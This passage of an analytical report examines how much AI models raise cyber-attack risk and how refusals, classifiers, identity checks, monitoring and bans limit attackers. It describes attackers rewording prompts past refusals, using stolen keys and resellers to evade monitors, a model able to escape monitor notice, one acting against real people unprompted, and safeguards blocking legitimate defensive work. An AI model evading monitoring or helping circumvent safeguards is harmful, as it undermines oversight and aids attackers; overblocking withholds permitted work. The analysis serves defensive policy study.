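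In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. None of the four factors explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts often estimated less uplift than the human ones, and were more certain.

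These estimates are organised expert opinions, not observations of what attackers did. The models also depend on the experts interpreting benchmark scores roughly correctly, and agents have since solved almost all of Cybench. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are useful mainly because a critic can change a particular estimate and see how much the result changes.

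### Inferring uplift from real cases

Real intrusions show how actual attackers use AI, but nobody can observe the same intrusion without it. Anthropic's September report describes GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist who pursued 42 organisations linked to European politics and gained internal access to at least 14. Anthropic counts such campaigns as work that would once have required a team. That is a reasonable professional judgment and suggests a gain in scale, but it rests on the investigators' estimate of what one person could have done without AI.

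How much an agent did by itself is a poor measure of the harm. Several of the most serious compromises in the report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Anthropic thinks autonomy mainly reduces an attacker's costs and increases speed and scale, while the possible payoff stays much the same. An attack is profitable on average if

$$pV > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the payoff and $C$ the cost of trying. A 2% chance of gaining $10,000 is worth $200. An attacker who needs $500 of labour per victim would leave such victims alone, but one who needs $50 of agent time would not. The agent has then created new victims without being any better at breaking in than a person.

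One case allows a rough comparison between the same attacker's manual and AI-run attacks. According to the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), the attacks he left to an AI system failed because they could not get past authentication, while his manual attacks succeeded and he stole data. He had chosen a DeepSeek model because other providers' controls blocked such misuse. On this evidence, the agent added nothing to his success rate. But the targets may have differed in difficulty, and the OECD's text is AI-generated.

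Sometimes even the basic facts are in dispute. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (OECD, 2026) notes that Mexican authorities denied a breach of government data in which attackers reportedly used Claude, but the OECD sided with the investigators and classified it as a real incident. It is hard to estimate how much smaller a breach would have been without AI when outsiders can't fully confirm that it took place.

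### Anthropic's ARiES score

Guru and colleagues scored Anthropic's 832 banned accounts using the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact to calculate risk, so the result is zero if any of the three is zero. ARiES adds its three parts instead.

A small example shows the difference. Let $T$, $M$ and $I$ be the person's threat, the model's contribution and the impact, each from 0 to 1, and suppose that the three count equally (Anthropic's actual weighting may differ):

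$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{3}\,(T+M+I)$$

An inexperienced user with no bad intentions experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The threat from the user is rated 0, the model's contribution 0.9, and the possible impact 0.6. Multiplying gives $0 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0$, so an investigator who relied on the multiplied score would ignore the account. Adding gives 50. The higher score is useful here because the model has produced something dangerous and Anthropic may need better safeguards.

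That 50 does not mean a 50% chance of a successful attack, since the user never intended one. An account with a threat of 0.9, a contribution of 0.6 and an impact of 0 would also score 50. This could happen if someone had used Claude to write working malware but Anthropic had found no sign of a victim. An attack needs all of its essential parts, but a sum can stay high when one is missing. Guru and colleagues accept this drawback of adding the values.

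The score does not measure uplift. In the simplified formula, a person with a threat of 0.9 and an impact of 0.6 would score 50 even if the model had contributed nothing. The model's contribution is also not the same as its advantage over the best alternative, because a free model might have done the same work equally well.

Guru and colleagues found that a person's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, and they take this as a sign that skill is a poor guide to how much uplift someone gets. The finding does show that some unskilled people cause serious concern, but to learn whether they gained more than skilled people, we would need to know what each could have done without Claude.

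### What counts of incidents can establish

Counting published attacks gives a wider view than any one company's records. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. It covers more than network intrusions, and many early entries are scams with cloned voices or faked video calls.

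| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The database classifies AI as doing attack work when it ran at least part of the attack itself, and classifies the other 197 cases as assistance to a person. It rates the evidence for AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33.

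The record shows that attackers have used AI in many operations and that agents did some of the work in dozens of them. It can't show how common such attacks are, because it includes only those that someone noticed and published. The expected number of recorded cases is the real number of attacks multiplied by the chance that each one is recorded. At the rate so far, 2026 would end with about 200 cases, 2.5 times as many as 2025. Attacks may have become 2.5 times as common. But the real number could also have stayed at, for example, 800 a year while the chance of being recorded rose from 10% to 25%, as more companies began looking for AI use and more journalists took an interest.

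If reporting had increased by the same proportion for every kind of attack, the share in which AI did the work (last column) would not have changed. Its rise from 16% to 45% is therefore better evidence of a real shift than the rise in the total. It could still overstate the shift if investigators now publish autonomous attacks more readily than ordinary ones, which seems likely given how much attention the GTG-1002 campaign received.

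Most of the cases also lack independent support. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, while 201 were reported by one and the other 31 appear only in incident databases. That one publisher may be an AI company or a security firm with a commercial interest. A company that monitors its models well can also appear to have more misuse than one that never checks.

Counts also depend on the compilers' rules for what to include. The Orca AI Incident Archive, another database, held 354 entries in September 2026, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). These included 85 pieces of research and 70 policy developments, and only 127 involved confirmed harm, so describing the total as 354 AI security incidents would be misleading. The archive filed 51 entries under agents used as weapons.

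Neither database is enough to measure uplift, because both list attacks that used AI but not what the same people would have achieved without it.

### How refusal enters the measure

Refusals reduce uplift only to the extent that they stop or delay the attacker. In the RAND trial, models refused requests from half of the participants with AI. Of those participants, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient. The trial therefore measured uplift with ordinary refusals in place, whereas AISI ran its range tests with the developers' classifiers off.

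A refusal rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can make several. If a model refuses a fraction $r$ of attempts and the attempts are independent, it refuses all of $k$ attempts with probability $r^k$. The chance that it complies at least once is

$$P(\text{at least one compliance}) = 1-r^k$$

In Jones and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time on real websites with added pages. At that rate, an attacker who tries three times has a 76% chance of getting the model to comply at least once, since $1-0.62^3 \approx 0.76$. Even if a model refuses 95% of attempts, twenty attempts give a 64% chance.

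| Refusal rate | Chance within 3 attempts | Chance within 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 76% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 95% | 14% | 64% | 14 |
| 99% | 3% | 18% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 2% | 693 |

Attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A model may refuse a request for a stable reason, in which case repeating it doesn't help. In the extreme case, the model always refuses 95% of the requests in a test and always answers the other 5%. Its average refusal rate is 95%, but an attacker who repeats one of those requests twenty times has only a 5% chance of success, not the 64% given by the formula.

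An attacker can also learn from each refusal, as the intruder in the OALABS logs seems to have done when he reworded his requests. If the refusal rate started at 95% and fell by ten percentage points with each new wording, the probability that at least one of three attempts would succeed is $1-0.95\times 0.85\times 0.75 \approx 39\%$, compared with 14% if the rate stayed at 95%.

An operation may also need the model to comply more than once. Suppose it has five steps, the model judges each one separately and refuses 95% of the time, and the attacker tries each step up to twenty times. The chance of getting through one step is about 64%, so the chance of getting through all five is $0.64^5$, or about 11%. Needing repeated compliance protects less if the attacker can do the refused steps by hand or give them to another model.

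Compliance is also not success, so a measure of uplift has to include the agent's ability and the alternative. Let $s$ be the chance that an attack succeeds if the model complies, and $a$ the chance with the best alternative, which the attacker uses if the model keeps refusing. If failed attempts cost nothing, then

$$\text{uplift} = (1-r^k)(s-a)$$

If the agent would succeed 60% of the time and the alternative 30%, the uplift without refusals is 30 percentage points. If the agent refuses 95% of the time and the attacker makes twenty independent attempts, the uplift falls to about 19 points. If the alternative improves to 55%, the uplift is only five points without refusals and about three with them. One company's refusals therefore make less difference to what an attacker can achieve as the models that anyone can download improve.

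The formula leaves out the drawbacks of failed attempts. Someone who has to ask twenty times loses time, and each request gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

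## Safeguards outside the model and where they stop

A model normally has no record of whether the person it has just refused tried the same thing yesterday in another session. The company that runs the model can have that record, and can also know who pays for the account and what victims of an attack have reported. System-level safeguards use this information. None of it proves that the target system's owner has agreed to a test, but much of it is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt.

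### Classifiers and fallback models

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the main model's inputs and outputs and flags dangerous activity. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block individual requests for plainly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. OpenAI also uses classifiers, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that for GPT-5.6 it added some that read the model's activations.

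A classifier sees much the same conversation as the model, so it adds little information about who is asking or why, but it does provide a second judgment. Its developer can train it to focus more on the work itself than on the justification given for it, and can update it without retraining the main model.

When a classifier flags a request, the company may send it to a fallback model instead of blocking it, according to OpenAI's help pages. If the fallback is weaker, an attacker can do less harm with its answer, and an honest user who was flagged by mistake still gets some help, though of lower quality. This suits a classifier that makes many mistakes.

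### Identity checks for defenders

Identity checks give a provider information that the conversation lacks. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

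The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue, the lower tier, reduces refusals on some models, but only Red relaxes GPT-6 Astra's standard safeguards. OpenAI warns that the model may still refuse approved users' requests, or the system may block them, for example when a request looks offensive or is too ambiguous.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, while organisations can also apply for Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Applicants identify themselves, describe their security work and state which security controls they have. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because the capabilities are more likely to be passed on or put to another use. Anthropic and the US government jointly conduct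 an in-depth review of every organisation that applies for Specialized Access.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems. A firm that wants to use the model on its clients' systems must apply separately for each service it offers, and a company officer must sign off. This is closer to the contract a human penetration tester signs, but Anthropic approves the service, not each client's permission, so an employee of an approved firm could still direct an agent at a stranger's network.

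Even so, an identity check can greatly improve the odds that a customer is honest. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply, 100 of them malicious, and the check admits 80% of the honest applicants and 4% of the attackers. The company then has 7,920 honest customers and four attackers, so the odds that a customer is honest rise from 99 to 1 to 1,980 to 1. By the earlier rule, $(1-m)B > mH$, the company can now justify helping with tasks whose potential harm is less than 1,980 times their benefit.

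Account theft can undo most of this gain. If thieves take over 0.5% of the honest accounts, they control about 40 accounts, ten times the number of attackers who passed the check. The odds fall to about 180 to 1. For a company with a reasonably good identity check, protecting approved accounts may therefore matter more than making the check stricter.

Both companies have tightened account security. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key, a small device they need to sign in. Anthropic has given Defense Access customers until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, the secret strings that programs send with each request to identify the customer. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

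The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Blue users and asked them to apply again.

### Giving the strongest models to a few organisations first

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, and later moved Glasswing's members to the Specialized Access tier. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers while planning a broad release of the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

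A developer that gives only a small group access can vet each member and learn how people use the model before it goes on sale. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic uses Glasswing to study the model's offensive abilities and design safeguards before a wider release.

Tests with the safeguards off show how much ability these restrictions block. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a cyber range with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

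Restricted release leaves defenders outside the group to protect their systems without the best tool. It also lets a company with a commercial interest choose the members. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to widen the group. Outsiders can't judge its choices when they don't know who the members are.

### Monitoring, bans and shared intelligence

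Monitoring across sessions supplies the history that a model lacks when an intruder divides an operation into small tasks. OpenAI says it made Astra's safeguards better at using context from several conversations, and gave them even more context for accounts it considers high-risk. Anthropic is developing signals for misuse by agents, such as long chains of steps without human direction. Neither company's announcement gives the share of attacks its monitoring catches, so these systems are hard to compare with the ones researchers have tested.

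When monitoring identifies an intruder, the AI company can ban the account, but that doesn't stop someone who has another. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when it banned the first. This was not an intrusion, and few criminals have Alibaba's resources, but it shows that bans achieve little when an AI company can't connect accounts belonging to the same organisation.

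Sharing intelligence lets a company learn what other companies, governments and victims know. Anthropic reports that it passes findings to authorities and industry partners, and it sometimes learns from outsiders. A tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led it to an influence operation in the Central African Republic. In another case, people running fake dating apps had used models from several companies for separate tasks, and Anthropic told the other companies what it had found. A victim of an intrusion could also provide information about an agent that looked harmless to the company running it.

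### Anthropic's finding of no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos

In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and said that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This looks like strong evidence for the company's newer safeguards.

The finding means something different for each class of model. Only approved organisations had access to Mythos, so a criminal would first have had to deceive or break into one of them. The lack of misuse is therefore evidence that restricting access worked, but little evidence of whether the model would have refused. Fable was available to the public, so the absence of known intrusions is more informative. But Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and the cases in the report end in August. One intruder in the report used stolen API keys for a month,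 so an operation that began late in the summer might not have been discovered yet.

The finding also depends on how well Anthropic can detect misuse. If $N$ operations took place and Anthropic had the same independent chance $d$ of detecting each, then

$$P(\text{none found}) = (1-d)^N$$

Suppose ten people used Fable for intrusions. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of detecting each one, it would miss all ten about 0.1% of the time. If it had a 10% chance, it would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Anthropic doesn't publish its detection rate or say how many Fable accounts it examined. An attacker who can get past Fable's safeguards is probably also better than average at avoiding detection, so Anthropic may detect these attackers less often than it detects ordinary misuse.

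Some organisations also have exemptions that let them use Fable or Mythos without Anthropic keeping their data. If the exemptions applied during the summer, Anthropic would have had fewer records to search from those customers, whom it also had the most reason to trust.

A failed attempt is better evidence than the absence of known cases. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities to train its own model. Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. In this case, a company with skill and money tested Fable's safeguards and found them too much trouble. But Anthropic is the only source, and Zhipu is a competitor.

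Criminals may have avoided Fable for the same reason, or they may not have needed it, since the operations in the report succeeded with models that were easier to use. The finding supports the view that Fable's safeguards discouraged intruders in its first summer, while weaker models were available. It doesn't show what would happen if Fable were the only model capable enough. It also concerns only malicious users, but in AISI's July test, Mythos 5 acted against real people although nobody had told it to.

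### Stolen keys and resellers

Every safeguard that relies on a customer's identity assumes that the customer is the one making the requests. Anthropic describes three groups of attackers for whom that assumption was false.

GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations, ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The account histories therefore mixed his malicious requests with the key owners' legitimate ones. In experiments by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, monitors were much less accurate when the same user also made many harmless requests. The key owners' requests gave the hacktivist this kind of cover.

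The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A key that expired after seven days would have shortened that period considerably, unless the thieves were still in the key owner's systems and could take the replacement.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier attacked hotel booking companies, broke into a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations and stole its keys for several providers. Using the same infrastructure, he then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed, which is evidence that restricted release can withstand a determined attacker. But the stolen keys had already given him access to the public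 models at someone else's expense.

Anthropic stresses that all of these keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody had broken into its own. It can limit what a key allows and how long it lasts, but it can't stop a customer from leaving one in a public program. Banning a stolen key also interrupts the work of its owner, who may not know about the theft.

Resellers also hide users from the provider, by buying access or using stolen accounts and then passing on other people's requests. One group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If so, Anthropic didn't know who was sending the requests, and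 the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model.

Anthropic looks for signs of resale and can require a suspicious user to prove their identity or lose access. This helps against new fraudulent accounts. When someone uses a stolen key, however, the provider has to notice that a genuine customer's activity has changed, and a customer who has just started using agents may produce a similar change.

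### False alarms and privacy

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It warned that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, tasks that don't appear related to security at all, and long-running agents. A simple calculation shows why long tasks are vulnerable. If a monitor checks each tool call and wrongly stops a fraction $f$ of them, the chance that it interrupts an honest task of $n$ calls is

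$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand calls, a task that makes 500 calls has a 39% chance of being interrupted, assuming the errors are independent. If most of the errors fall on a few unusual tasks, other users will see fewer errors. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When a company runs Astra through the API, the task stops, and there may be nobody watching.

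Anthropic lets everyone use its general models to review code and find weaknesses in their own programs, but its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an exploit works. In the Cybench experiment, Fable 5 or its filters stopped all 117 attempts at practice exercises. Such blocking would seriously hinder a student, whose main remedy is to apply for verified access. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is too slow for a defender in the middle of an attack.

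Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, because investigators need stored conversations to examine. Anthropic's verification programme requires customers to let the company retain data and, by default, to allow human review of automated flags. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support this review, so most customers there can't join the programme. A security firm's retained conversations may describe weaknesses that its clients haven't fixed, which would be very useful to anyone who stole them.

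Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, under an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it is ready, organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos may use the programme without data retention. This is a reasonable concession to customers with strict confidentiality duties, but it leaves Anthropic with less evidence if a customer's employee or a thief misuses the account.

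### Other providers and open-weight models

A provider can monitor only the traffic that reaches it. The attackers in Mexico used Claude for the intrusion and GPT-4.1 to summarise stolen data, so neither provider saw the whole operation. GTG-50020 held keys for several providers. Providers can combine what they saw by sharing intelligence, but usually only after somebody has discovered the attack. To do so sooner, they would have to compare their customers' activity continuously, which would make the privacy problem much worse.

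No provider can monitor how an open-weight model is used, since anyone can download it and run it on a private computer. AISI points out that classifiers, monitoring and bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer permanently loses by publishing the weights. Refusal training doesn't replace these safeguards, because people with the weights can often remove it easily.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best commercial models on cyber tasks. AISI treats this gap as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Price is unlikely to deter attackers. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

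The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that the model's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop exploits, so an attacker might not even have to remove the safeguards.

Later that month, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model helped with offensive work without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and finished one run in ten. Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic five months earlier, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

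Kimi K3 was much further behind on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. It scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. A single figure for the gap therefore hides large differences between skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a more recent estimate from an index of cyber tests by the research organisation Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 is the leading open-weight model.

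If AISI's 4-to-7-month range also held for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. AISI doesn't make this prediction, and the gap could widen, but the estimate indicates roughly how long restricted release might delay an attacker willing to wait.

Safeguards on commercial models may also slow the progress of open-weight ones, because some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger models, a method called distillation. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 might be relatively weak at exploits because Claude's classifiers kept such material out of the outputs that Moonshot allegedly collected. But Anthropic's own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous cyber abilities even when the collected conversations contain little about security. Developers can also get training data from providers with weaker safeguards,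 as Zhipu did when it moved from Fable to less protected models.

Keeping all weights secret would also remove some protection. Organisations can run open-weight models without sending confidential data to anyone, and researchers can study them in ways that a commercial service doesn't allow. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder.

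### Better judgement or tighter control

Developers disagree more about which kind of safeguard deserves more effort than about whether to use both. The argument for improving the model's judgement is that a refusal works wherever the request comes from. An intruder with a stolen key looks like a trusted customer, but the model can still recognise an openly criminal request. It can also refuse at once, whereas a monitor may need many steps to gather enough evidence.

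In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around cyber refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. However, Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes escape notice when testers told it to, which is a problem for some monitors. This matters most for catching a model's own misconduct, because a monitor looking for intruders can also use the agent's actions.

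The case for controls on access and use is that some requests give no reliable sign of whether the user has permission, so even a model with perfect judgement couldn't settle them. With identity checks, a company can accept a request from a hospital's security team and refuse the same request from an anonymous account. OpenAI makes this argument for its own access programme, which it says should combine stronger safeguards for more capable models with easier access for legitimate defenders. A company can also withdraw access from someone who abuses it, or tighten a classifier after an attack.

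Training and identity checks suit different requests. Training is the better choice for requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as planning how to extort a victim, because the model already has the information it needs to judge them. Identity checks can do more for a request such as scanning a company's network, which is acceptable only if the user has permission. OpenAI now combines the two for accounts it considers high-risk. The account system passes its assessment to Astra, which OpenAI trained to respond by refusing a wider range of dual-use work.

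A small model of an attack shows how much the two kinds of safeguard depend on each other. Suppose a model refuses each attempt with probability $r$, and that after each refusal the company bans the account with probability $b$. The attacker keeps trying until the model complies or the ban comes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model complies first is

$$P = \frac{1-r}{1-r+rb}$$

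The table uses OpenAI's two refusal rates, with invented chances of a ban.

| Refusal rate | No bans | 10% chance of a ban per refusal | 50% chance of a ban per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% | 87% | 58% |
| 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 100% | 48% | 16% |

With no bans, the higher refusal rate only slows a patient attacker down. If each refusal carries a 50% chance of a ban, the higher rate cuts the attacker's chance of success from 58% to 16%, because more refusals mean more chances of being banned. With five stolen accounts that the company can't link to each other, the attacker's chance rises back to about 57%. An open-weight model has no account to ban, so $b$ is zero and the attacker eventually succeeds at any refusal rate below 100%.
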